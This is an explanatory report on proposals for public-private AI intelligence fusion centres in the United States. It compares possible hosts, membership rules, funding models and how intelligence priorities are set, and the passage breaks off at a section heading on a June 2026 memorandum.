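# Public-private AI intelligence fusion centres: structure, governance and conflicts of interest

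## What a fusion centre is and why governments want one for AI

A fusion centre is a standing body that combines information from several organisations into shared assessments. The term became common in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress wrote it into law in August 2007. The law, now part of the U.S. Code, defines a fusion centre as a joint effort in which two or more government agencies pool resources, expertise or information against crime and terrorism. The definition does not mention companies, which appear only in the guidelines for state and local centres. Those guidelines call for a governing structure of police, other emergency responders and, "as appropriate", the private sector.

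A public-private AI intelligence fusion centre would give companies a much larger role. Government analysts and AI company staff would pool what they know about AI development and misuse around the world and use it to write assessments. The companies would mainly be frontier developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the most capable general AI models.

Several US research institutes have called for a centre of this kind, and they can cite the events of 2026 in support. That spring Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because of what it could do in cyberattacks. On 12 June the US government forced the company to take down Mythos and a safeguarded version, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Access returned on 30 June. Hersman (2026) writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the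 two sides had no shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went. Hersman, who once ran the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants a standing AI Threat Fusion Center in place before the next such crisis, which she fears will involve biology.

### From a question to a report

The intelligence cycle is the standard description of how agencies turn a question into an answer. Its simplest form has five steps: question, collection, analysis, report and feedback. Agencies divide the cycle differently, but the number of steps matters little. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* also lists five, but it includes processing raw material as a step and treats the reader's new questions as the start of the next round. The Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works*, which covers all 18 US intelligence organisations, lists six.

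In a hypothetical case, the US National Security Council asks whether a foreign laboratory could, within a year, have a model able to break into well-defended networks. A question that officials formally put to intelligence bodies is called an intelligence requirement. Analysts first list what they already know and what they still need to find out. Collectors then look for the missing information in published papers, intercepted messages, human sources and satellite images of a data centre under construction. Much of this arrives in a form that analysts cannot use, so specialists translate, decode and sort it. The analysts then work out how the information fits together, which sources to believe and what might happen next, and they often add an alternative scenario in case they are wrong. The report goes to the officials who asked for it. They may reply that it came too late, or ask how the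 answer would change if the laboratory lost its supply of chips, and the process begins again.

In practice the steps overlap. Analysts who notice gaps while drafting ask for more collection, and agencies review the quality of the work throughout.

Fusion changes the middle of the intelligence cycle. Without it, each organisation collects and analyses information on its own and, at best, passes a finished report to the others, who never see what its analysts thought unimportant. In a fusion centre, people from different organisations look at one another's material before anyone has settled what it means, so a detail that one organisation would have discarded can match something that another has been trying to explain.

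The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, similarly hoped that combining information from government and the private sector in state and local centres would give a more accurate picture of risk. Its report *A Summary of Fusion Centers* lists the need for a broader range of data as one of at least four presumptions behind the case for such centres. This is only a presumption, because pooling data can also make the picture less accurate. If a company and an agency both heard a rumour from the same engineer, and neither knows where the other got it, one weak source looks like two independent ones.

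A company's influence depends largely on the step at which it joins the work. A company that only hands over data takes part in collection. If its staff help to write the assessment, they take part in analysis, and if they help to choose the question, they shape every later step. The guidelines under the 2007 law allow private-sector involvement in "all relevant phases" of the work, through full-time representatives or a looser liaison.

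### What the centre would produce

For AI, this process yields three broad kinds of document. They have different readers, and governments and companies have built different bodies to produce them.

| Product | A typical question | Who acts on it | Body suited to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic assessment | How fast is a rival country's AI advancing? | Senior officials, over months | Fusion centre |
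| Threat warning | Who is misusing a model, and for what? | Company security teams and government agencies, within hours or days | Fusion centre if the evidence is secret, ISAC if companies can share it among themselves |
| Technical alert | Which software flaw needs a patch? | Whoever runs the software, at once | Clearinghouse or ISAC |

The products also differ in how easily they can be checked. A technical alert identifies a program, a version and a fault, so a competent engineer can often test it the same day. A threat warning identifies an actor or an account that investigators can examine. A strategic assessment may never be clearly confirmed or refuted. For example, Rosen and Covino's memo *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts China's AI ecosystem roughly seven to eight months behind the US frontier, but such an estimate can change considerably depending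 on which models and tasks are compared.

Rosen and Covino want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, to monitor this gap continuously. Its staff would track foreign computing infrastructure, models and research pipelines, the movement of skilled people, and official doctrine on AI. Certain readings would trigger a response agreed in advance, such as tighter export controls or more money for automated defence. Changing the estimate by a few months could therefore shut some companies out of a market and give others access to government funding.

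An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) does more routine work. It is usually run by industry, and companies use it to exchange security warnings. IT-ISAC, the centre for information technology firms, says in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that it looks at the whole range of threats and sends members ranked reports that they can act on. Members also trade information in a technical committee and special interest groups. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for a separate AI-ISAC to promote the sharing of intelligence on threats to AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By February 2026, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which leads civilian cyber defence in the United States, could report only an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA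 official says* (2026).

IT-ISAC opposes the plan, arguing that AI is a tool attackers use, like phishing or customised malware, and that phishing has no ISAC of its own. It says the government can already share intelligence about AI threats through existing channels. IT-ISAC has its own position to protect, but its argument is hard to fault for technical alerts and many warnings, because a security team wants one ranked list of threats, whichever tool the attacker used. The argument is much weaker for the strategic question. Few firms would join an ISAC to learn how many chips a Chinese laboratory has, and Hersman points out that ISACs deal with cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities, while the threats that worry her most are classified.

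A clearinghouse receives, sorts and passes on reports but does little analysis. In July, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. A clearinghouse like this can work well without analysing who would exploit a flaw or why.

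### Who knows what

A frontier developer's most valuable knowledge is what its unreleased models can do. Rosen and Covino note that companies typically use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has agreements with developers that appear to cover only models meant for the public. Testing of internal models is voluntary and patchy. Officials who judge the state of the art by released products may therefore be a full generation behind.

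Developers can also see from their logs which accounts ask for help with pathogens or malware, what the model answered, and whether a banned customer seems to have come back under another name. The same logs can reveal attempts to copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Distillation can reproduce some of the original model's abilities, but doing it on a large scale usually takes a great many queries, which leave traces in the developer's logs.

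Each company can see only its own customers, though. A user banned by one developer can go to a competitor, and when someone runs a freely downloadable model on their own machines, no company has a log of it.

Governments hold information that companies cannot lawfully obtain. An intelligence agency may use intercepted communications, human sources and satellites to learn what a foreign laboratory is training, how it obtains its chips, or whether a weapons programme has begun hiring AI specialists. Agencies keep much of this secret because publishing it would expose their sources. Hersman argues that developers still need this information, because without data on real adversaries they design their safeguards around theoretical risks.

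Hersman's main example is biology. She cites a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, but adds that it measures knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. A developer can run tests like this on a new model before outsiders know about it, but usually cannot tell whether a person asking about a virus works for a vaccine firm or a state weapons programme. An intelligence agency may know that the programme exists, and even who works there, without knowing that one of them has an account. Attacks are common in cyber defence, and people have built channels for unclassified warnings, but Hersman writes that government and industry have no established mechanism for biological misuse.

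Global trends are even harder for a government or a company to judge alone. Measuring one country's lead over another requires knowing both countries' positions, and each party has a good view of only one. An agency that compares a secret foreign model with the best American model on public sale will underestimate the American lead, while a company that compares its own unreleased model with the best foreign model on public sale will overestimate it. If a foreign laboratory reached its scores partly by copying an American model through distillation, the scores also overstate what it could do alone. The evidence of copying is in the American company's logs, but the best evidence about the laboratory's chips and researchers may be in classified files. Individual developers also do not know how far their American competitors have progressed internally, and companies that share such information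 with each other risk trouble under competition law.

The material is scattered inside government too. Rosen and Covino regard ODNI as the natural place for classified intelligence and CAISI as better placed to see what industry reports, so they would make ODNI a "federal fusion point" to combine the two. CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, can support voluntary sharing and unclassified tests, but Hersman thinks existing structures lack the legal authority, secure computers and highly cleared staff for joint classified work. She is advocating for a new institution, however, and a determined government could give some of those things to an office it already has.

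### What exists so far, and who has a stake

As far as is publicly known, no body performed all the functions of an AI fusion centre as of December 2026. The nearest by name is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump announced in October. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that it is meant to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), it is also meant to carry out an accord with six frontier developers, and the DNI may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The task force told AI companies to report incidents when it began work on a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force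 starts work with a 120-day clock*). Coordination, incident reports and standards could all feed a fusion centre, but they leave out its core task, in which people from government and industry examine the same evidence together and write a judgement. The CIA has begun to brief leading US companies on China's AI work, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026), but a briefing is not joint analysis either.

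Any centre that did take on the core task would face a difficulty that better technology cannot remove, because the companies that know most about AI also gain or lose from the centre's assessments. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. According to R&D World, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had telephoned to argue that the order's 90-day review window would slow American laboratories against China. A fusion centre would have to assess how close China is and how much a 90-day delay would matter, relying partly on information from companies like Musk's and Zuckerberg's. The government also has its own stakes, since it both buys from these companies and regulates them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists agreements with eight AI companies to put their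 systems on the military's classified networks. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Trump chose the DNI and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers, to lead the Super Intelligence Force.

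## Who hosts the centre, who belongs and who pays

The host of a fusion centre is the organisation that houses it, employs its core staff and is legally responsible for it. Four kinds of organisation could plausibly host one for AI: an intelligence body, a civilian department, an industry-run association, or a non-profit that works with both government and industry. The choice of host largely determines which secrets the centre can read, which companies will trust it and how easily a new administration can close it.

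### An intelligence body

Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which President George W. Bush created by executive order in August 2004 to replace the smaller Terrorist Threat Integration Center. Congress then wrote it into law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC)* (2018), its job is to analyse and integrate all the terrorism intelligence the US government holds, except material that concerns only domestic terrorism. It must also make sure that other agencies get the intelligence they need, including for their own independent analysis.

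The law places NCTC inside ODNI but gives its director some independence. According to the text in Lexaris' *National Counterterrorism Center*, the President appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director may hold no other post in the executive branch. In the version of the law in PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense*, the director reports to the DNI on the budget and on analysis, and to the President on the planning of joint operations. Many of the centre's analysts are on detail, meaning another agency employs them and lends them to the centre. They know their home agency's files and whom to ring when a file is unclear.

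All of this works among government agencies, which the President can order to share information. An AI centre would depend on companies, most of which would take part voluntarily. Copying the exception for domestic terrorism would also cause problems, because the leading US developers have many American customers and so much of what an AI centre would want to see is domestic. Hersman credits NCTC with legal rules that protect information about Americans, and she would keep her proposed centre out of both foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement.

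Staff at Hersman's centre would exchange company secrets and classified threat data with members every day, write risk assessments, run classified tests of frontier models and collect companies' reports of suspicious behaviour. They would also judge whether releasing certain research data could help someone build a weapon, and pass on warnings in a crisis. The centre would start with biology and then expand, giving priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Hersman wants it to fill gaps without duplicating other bodies' work, but its classified testing would be close to what CAISI already does, so the two would need a clear division of labour.

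The core staff would be experts whom the government has cleared to read secrets. Others would serve for a limited time, as military reservists do, or come as liaison officers from other agencies. Companies and government would share the costs and governance, which Hersman thinks would keep information and benefits moving in both directions. NCTC offers no precedent for shared governance, since its director answers only to the DNI and the President. Hersman does not name a host, and lists choosing a "primary residence" among the tasks for day one. But the computers, buildings and legal powers she asks for are those of the intelligence community, which makes ODNI the obvious candidate. She saw the 120 days after her article of 15 July 2026 as the time to begin. That period ended in mid-November, and no such centre has appeared in public.

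ODNI is poorly placed to host a new centre. It was created because agencies failed to share threat information before September 2001, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which reported the office's latest staff cuts in July. The cuts began in August 2025, when ODNI had nearly 1,850 employees, according to NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She’s Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office’s Staff*. 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* reported that Gabbard, then the DNI, had decided to dissolve three of the office's centres and fold their work into other units. One dealt with cyber threats and another with weapons proliferation and biosecurity, all specialities that an AI centre on Hersman's lines would need. NCTC survived, but with drug trafficking added to its work.

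A statute protects a centre less than it appears to. Congress had also written the biosecurity centre into law, and the text on GovInfo makes it the main US organisation for integrating intelligence on proliferation. Borrowed staff are even easier to lose, because a director can return them without firing anyone. In June 2026 the acting DNI, Bill Pulte, dismissed six people and sent 45 back to their home agencies, but left the counter-terrorism group alone, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* reports that the office had completed a fourth round by August, and that Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed a cap of 650 full-time staff, compared with 1,600 to 2,000 in the past.

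In May 2026, before that summer's layoffs, Rosen and Covino proposed making ODNI the fusion point, with help from CAISI, without creating a new centre. The office of ODNI's existing manager for emerging and disruptive technologies would track foreign AI. New channels, modelled on an existing scheme for critical infrastructure, would carry warnings to federal agencies' chief AI officers and to industry.

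This would be quicker than Hersman's plan because both offices already exist. But companies would supply information and read the results without joining in the analysis. That keeps their interests out of the drafting, but it also defeats most of the purpose of fusion. Rosen and Covino would involve companies more for one narrow purpose. They want ODNI to help set up an exchange of large model and cloud providers to find and disrupt AI agents that carry out cyberattacks.

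The National Security Act may offer a middle course. Its table of contents, on ODNI's website, lists one section for NCTC and another for "national intelligence centers" in general. A DNI might therefore be able to open an AI centre without waiting for Congress, though a later DNI could presumably close it just as quickly.

### A civilian department

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, shows how quickly a department can act under an executive order. President Trump signed Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, giving the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). It launched on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. The White House said that the builders had relied on the government's "existing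 authorities and resources", which saved time but suggests that the project received little new money.

The Treasury is an unusual host for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and banks helped to bring it there. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them sending money, and that this helped to alert the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Accounts differ slightly on who runs the clearinghouse. The Record, in *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, describes it as housed in the Treasury with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), says that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it jointly.

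People who use AI to find software flaws report them to Gold Eagle's platform, which checks the reports, removes duplicates and ranks them. The platform then sends selected reports to VINCE, a system that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has run since 2020. Coordinators there contact the software's maker and agree on when to fix the flaw and when to publish it. A White House official told The Record that engineers from industry and government do the sorting and fixing as one team. In that respect Gold Eagle already works like a fusion centre, although testing can usually settle the questions it handles.

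A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported serious doubts among security experts. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that the Treasury is not responsible for coordinating repairs and lacks the relationships that CISA and Carnegie Mellon have built with researchers over decades. She thought the Carnegie Mellon team had too little money to hire enough analysts, which could leave reports unread for weeks or months. Alex Stamos of Corridor saw no need for the scheme and wanted the government to restaff CISA, to which Congress had assigned this kind of work. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the makers of the software.

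These experts work for security companies, and Chainguard leads a rival scheme, so they are not neutral. Even so, Moussouris said Gold Eagle could do real good if it checked reports before they reached overworked programmers, and Lorenc thought the government was well placed to tell people which flaws matter and what to do about them. Moussouris also warned that so many unrepaired flaws in one place would attract hackers. An AI fusion centre would attract them even more, because it would hold secret intelligence and unreleased test results together.

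The Treasury has another drawback as a host, because it contains one of the main bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank sharing flaws with Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. It is harder to get members to speak candidly when the host also supervises them, and the same would be true of any AI centre inside an agency that licensed models.

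Gold Eagle's legal basis is also temporary. It depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share threat data. The official who briefed The Record said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. A stopgap funding bill that the House passed in September extends the act only to 11 December 2026, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). In Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026), a security executive says some organisations stopped sharing altogether when the act briefly lapsed in 2025.

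CAISI is the other civilian candidate to host the centre in the United States. Developers already know it as a tester of their models, but it has no statute of its own, so a later Commerce Secretary could remake it. Secretary Howard Lutnick did this in June 2025, when he turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. Rosen and Covino want Congress to give it a legal mandate and at least $84 million a year.

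CAISI also chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members of November 2024: the Department of Defense, including the NSA; the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. They lend one another specialists and equipment, develop tests and carry out joint risk assessments. TRAINS is roughly half of a fusion centre. Specialists from fields as different as biology and codebreaking can study the same model together, but the listed members are all government bodies, so the model's developers are not part of the group that assesses it.

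Britain has made a similar choice. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Companies voluntarily give it access to their models, and it works with the intelligence and cyber agencies but is not part of them. Its civilian status probably lets it recruit researchers and talk to American companies more easily than an intelligence agency could. But the institute mainly does testing and research, and as far as is publicly known, it has no standing group in which company staff and intelligence analysts write assessments together.

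American proposals treat the British institute as a partner. Rosen and Covino suggest joint tests and staff exchanges, partly to stretch CAISI's resources. Hersman thinks a fully joint centre would take too long to negotiate and prefers a network of national bodies, which could later include Australia, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. She also expects the United States and Britain to widen their lead in knowledge over most other states, because few foreign governments have much access to frontier models. Several other countries have AI safety institutes, which form an international network, but no public-private AI fusion centre has come to light in any of those countries.

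### An industry body

Companies can set up an ISAC without a statute or presidential order. In May 2026, eight large US communications companies, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, founded a non-profit ISAC to deal with AI-driven attacks, according to BriefGlance's *Telecom Giants Unite, Form C2 ISAC to Fight AI-Powered Cyber Threats* (2026). The disadvantage is that large founders can shape the body around their own problems before any small firm joins.

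The AI-ISAC proposed in the White House's July 2025 plan would be a public-private hybrid. The plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to create it. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology, since the others serve sectors such as water or finance. In February 2026 the government had still not decided who would run the centre. Nick Andersen of CISA said that a draft memo with several options was circulating among the agencies and, according to Nextgov, told reporters that officials were looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership. No launch has become public since.

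Andersen also wanted to get the design right so that industry would not create a parallel group. A private body, the International Association of Certified ISAOs, had already opened an AI-ISAC at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida in October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (2025). It has no apparent connection with the one the White House ordered.

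Some ISACs have been funded mainly with public money. For more than two decades the federal government supported the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which helps state and local governments watch for cyberattacks and recover from them. In a May 2026 letter, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer complained that the Department of Homeland Security had suspended this funding the year before, although Congress had mandated it (Senate Democrats, 2026). MS-ISAC now charges for membership. By February 2026 eleven states had agreed to pay for everyone within their borders, according to the Center for Internet Security's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026). In other states, smaller units of government may be paying separately, but fees are hardest on small and rural governments, which, as Schumer points out, have the least expertise.

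In September 2026 MS-ISAC's parent organisation, the Center for Internet Security (2026), began a pilot with OpenAI to help state and local governments defend themselves with AI. The project is sensible, and nothing suggests that OpenAI is replacing the lost grant. But the Center has just lost its main source of public money, and it now works closely with a company whose models it may one day have to warn its members about.

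An ISAC made up of frontier developers would have this problem from the start. It might have half a dozen large members, and if one disliked an assessment and left, the ISAC could lose a sixth of its budget. The state-backed version might avoid this, but only if the government kept paying.

### A non-profit in between

The Frontier Security Institute presents itself as a clearinghouse between frontier developers and the US government. Competition law discourages developers from sharing findings directly with each other, so the institute collects findings from several of them, removes the developers' names and puts the results into a form officials can use. It is an independently governed affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Meets National Security*, it is also working with the company Scale AI on a framework for testing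 models for the Pentagon, and with George Mason University on a course for policymakers.

Removing names makes companies more willing to talk, but it also removes information that analysts need. An official who reads that "a developer" has seen its model help with a dangerous pathogen cannot ask which model it was, or tell whether a second such report comes from the same company. The go-between could keep the names and answer such questions itself, but the analysts would then depend on its judgement and neutrality. The institute's home page names partners but no funders. Its partners include an AI company and its parent is an advocacy group, and a sceptic could see either connection as a reason for doubt.

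A federally funded research and development centre has a much firmer legal position. A university or non-profit runs it with long-term sponsorship from a government agency. Federal contracting rules require it to be objective, independent and free of organisational conflicts of interest, meaning stakes the centre as a whole might have in the result. They also generally bar it from competing with private companies. K&L Gates points out that these rules exist so that companies can share sensitive data without fear that a competitor will benefit. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs VINCE, is such a centre, and the law firm sees the institute's place in Gold Eagle as a deliberate choice.

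One of the memos in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes expanding these centres' role to include assessing frontier models under Order 14409's early-access scheme. It names four candidates, including the Software Engineering Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. Their sponsors restrict outside work, so developers could not pay them or control their income. The centres also have secure buildings and specialists who already do classified work. They would report whether a model exceeded a threshold, and the director of the NSA would still make the final decision.

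The same features would suit a fusion centre, but the centre would still depend on government. Its sponsor supplies the money and has a right to full disclosure of its affairs, which K&L Gates thinks could conflict with companies' expectations of confidentiality. The firm also notes that the Pentagon sponsors the Software Engineering Institute while the Treasury leads Gold Eagle, and that such a centre can work for agencies other than its sponsor only under limited conditions. It is also unclear whether sending data to a university counts as sharing it with the federal government, which affects a company's legal protection.

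On 17 September, however, CISA moved its own programme for reporting flaws from Carnegie Mellon's VINCE to a new version that it manages itself, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026). If Gold Eagle follows, the legal question may become simpler, but companies will lose the independent custodian.

### Who gets a seat

The simplest rule would admit only frontier developers. They know the most about the strongest models, and there are few of them, which makes vetting easier. Hersman's plan starts with them and leaves room for new companies to join later. But members would learn about threats before competitors outside the centre, and would have a say in assessments that affect the whole industry, including the companies left out.

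CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to plan cyber defence with companies. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the collaborative never published clear criteria for membership, and its first members were mostly large cloud and security firms such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. CISA's own advisory committee eventually told the agency to explain who could join and how. Gold Eagle has been no more open about membership. The administration did not name the participating companies at its launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported, although Anthropic had said it would take part.

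There is a good case for including chip makers and cloud companies. A chip maker knows who has ordered how many processors, and a cloud company may notice that a customer with no obvious business has rented enough of them to train a large model. This information can be more useful than anything in a developer's logs for judging how fast a foreign laboratory is advancing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a project on protecting AI systems from theft that brings together AI companies, security officials, data centre operators and chip providers, so such a group is possible. But a chip maker loses sales when the government tightens export controls, so it might be better for it to supply data than to help write any estimate of China's progress.

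Small developers face a more practical obstacle, which is cost. A company of forty people pays about as much for vetted staff and secure rooms as one team in a company of four thousand. It would be cheaper for several small firms to share a seat and choose a representative together, though they might hesitate to confide in someone who also works for their rivals.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. They have few logs to share, but they may have the most to lose. A finding that downloadable models are too dangerous could end their business and help companies that sell access to closed models. If the centre leaves these developers out, its information about open models will come mainly from their competitors. Gold Eagle at least treats open-source programmers, many of them volunteers, as partners. Moussouris remarked that Gold Eagle's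 attempt to coordinate the search for flaws "only works on the people inside the tent", and the same limit applies here.

A fair solution would be to publish criteria based on what a member can contribute, and to let companies take part in only some subjects. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends similar criteria for companies that want early access to frontier models, arguing that without them, officials will favour firms they already know and end up picking market winners.

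Citizenship limits membership further. Hersman expects the vetted group of company staff to remain small and include only US citizens, and she considers it neither realistic nor appropriate to spread secrets widely through companies that employ many foreigners. Suppose a Canadian on a developer's biosecurity team designed its filter for questions about pathogens, and the centre learns from a secret source how a weapons programme disguises its questions. The centre can tell the team's American manager, who must then ask the Canadian to change the filter without explaining why. Hersman would allow one-time briefings for people outside the core group and have the centre write less secret versions of its reports. Both would help, but the Canadian might still have to guess what to change.

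### Who pays

An AI fusion centre would not be very expensive by government standards. An ODNI fact sheet put the yearly savings from shrinking its biosecurity centre at about $29 million and from shrinking its cyber centre at about $10 million. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests, as starting points only, $30 million to $75 million for the first year of its testing scheme and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. These figures measure different things, but they all suggest a cost of tens of millions of dollars a year. Classified computing is the item most likely to push the total up.

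Companies could easily afford that, which is an argument for letting them pay. Hersman suggests that they contribute staff and other help in kind, in return for relief from some legal risks. Her options include secondments for which the government does not reimburse the employer. This avoids the problem of the gap between government and industry salaries, but someone who helps to write an assessment would then be paid by a company that the assessment may affect. Public money creates less of a conflict of interest, but the experience of MS-ISAC and ODNI suggests that it is not very reliable. A publicly funded centre would be safer with its own budget line than with whatever its host could spare, although MS-ISAC lost even money that Congress had mandated.

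An intelligence body is hard to avoid as the host for joint work on secret material, because it already holds the intelligence and most of the people allowed to read it work there. A federally funded research centre could hold the companies' data instead and let analysts from both sides work on it under fixed rules, provided the law settled what the centre's sponsor may see. Technical alerts need much less secrecy, so an ISAC or a civilian department can handle them.

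| Host | Legal basis | Staff | Members | Money | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence body (NCTC, plans for ODNI) | Statute or executive order | Vetted analysts, many on loan | Agencies; also frontier developers in Hersman's plan | Intelligence budget; companies share costs in Hersman's plan | Cuts at ODNI, wary companies, US citizens only |
| Civilian department (Gold Eagle, CAISI) | Executive order or a minister's decision | Officials and technical specialists; industry engineers in Gold Eagle | Agencies and companies that volunteer | Department budgets | Less access to secrets; the host may also regulate members |
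| Industry body (ISACs) | Agreement among members | The body's own analysts and members' security teams | Companies that join; state and local governments in MS-ISAC | Fees, sometimes federal grants | Dependence on a few large members or on grants |
| Non-profit (Frontier Security Institute, federally funded research centres) | Private charter, or a sponsoring agreement under federal contract rules | Researchers, some with clearances | Usually none; companies and agencies supply data | Donors and partners, or the sponsoring agency | No power to demand data; ties to funders or sponsor |

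## Who decides which questions the centre answers

Whoever hosts a fusion centre, a poor choice of questions can mislead officials even if every answer is accurate. An AI centre might well receive the questions "How far behind are Chinese laboratories?" and "How secure are our own members' models?" American developers have little to fear from the China question. If China is close, they can argue that the government must not slow them down, and if it is far behind, they look good. But a developer whose security is found to be weak could lose customers, contracts or permission to release a model. A centre that wrote ten accurate reports on China and none on its members' security would leave the government badly informed.

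The answers also depend on each other. Nobody can estimate how long an American lead will last without knowing how well American developers protect their models, because a foreign spy agency could close much of the gap overnight by stealing the best model from one of them.

### How a question becomes an intelligence requirement

US intelligence agencies receive more questions than they can answer, so the government ranks the questions in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. The ranking is secret, but the rules for making it are public. Under an early version of the rules, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 204* (2007), the President approved a list of topics, and officials then set a priority for each country or non-state group that mattered to a topic. This produced a matrix in which one cell might hold the priority for artificial intelligence in China.

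Under the *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the President and the National Security Advisor choose the top tier of priorities. Cabinet secretaries and the heads of intelligence agencies submit requests. For each topic, a senior official called an Intelligence Topic Expert weighs the competing requests and recommends an order to the Director, who approves it. Only the Director can change a priority afterwards. John Ratcliffe, then Director, signed the latest public version of the directive in January 2021.

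Suppose the Commerce Secretary is about to revise the export rules for chips and wants to know how far behind the Chinese laboratories are. The Secretary's department submits the question, and ODNI's manager for emerging technologies can support it by pointing out what the agencies do not yet know. If the DNI approves, the topic gets a code, which agencies put on their collection requests and analysis plans so that managers can see who is working on it. ODNI stores the finished reports in a central library and checks them against the priorities, and the DNI tells the President once a year how well the agencies have responded. The priorities also influence budgets. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls the framework "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for managing US intelligence.

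Companies have no role in this process. A developer that wants a question on the list has to persuade an official to ask it. Because the developer cannot see the list, it may lobby for a question that the agencies are already studying. The 2021 directive provides for a version of the list that ODNI can release to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A fusion centre would probably need a similar version for company staff with clearances.

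Public documents do not show exactly where AI ranks in the framework. In May 2026 Rosen and Covino urged ODNI to track foreign AI as a top-tier priority. The following month President Trump ordered the DNI to prioritise collection and analysis on it, including chips, models, applications and other countries' AI policies, but the order did not specify a tier. The China question fits this order well, but the security question does not, because the framework directs intelligence agencies and an American company's defences are not a foreign technology. Agencies can study the foreign spies who want to break in, but somebody has to examine the company to find out whether the spies would succeed.

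The framework may also be too slow for AI. President Biden told the deputies of the National Security Council to update the presidential priorities at least every two years, according to ExecutiveGov. Rosen and Covino cite an estimate that model performance doubles every four months, which would mean up to six doublings between reviews. The DNI can change the priorities at any time to deal with an emerging issue, but for AI such changes would have to become routine.

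One of the 2021 revisions should worry developers with customers abroad. The previous version required officials to consider the harm to American commercial interests if certain surveillance became public, but Ratcliffe's version mentions only the risk of exposing the priorities themselves. ODNI said at the time that the presidential directive behind the older wording was still in force, so the practical effect may be small. But the commercial risk is real, and in December 2026 China said it was "gravely concerned" by the reported CIA briefings on its AI work (Stan, 2026, *China 'gravely concerned' by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*).

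### The memorandum of June 2026

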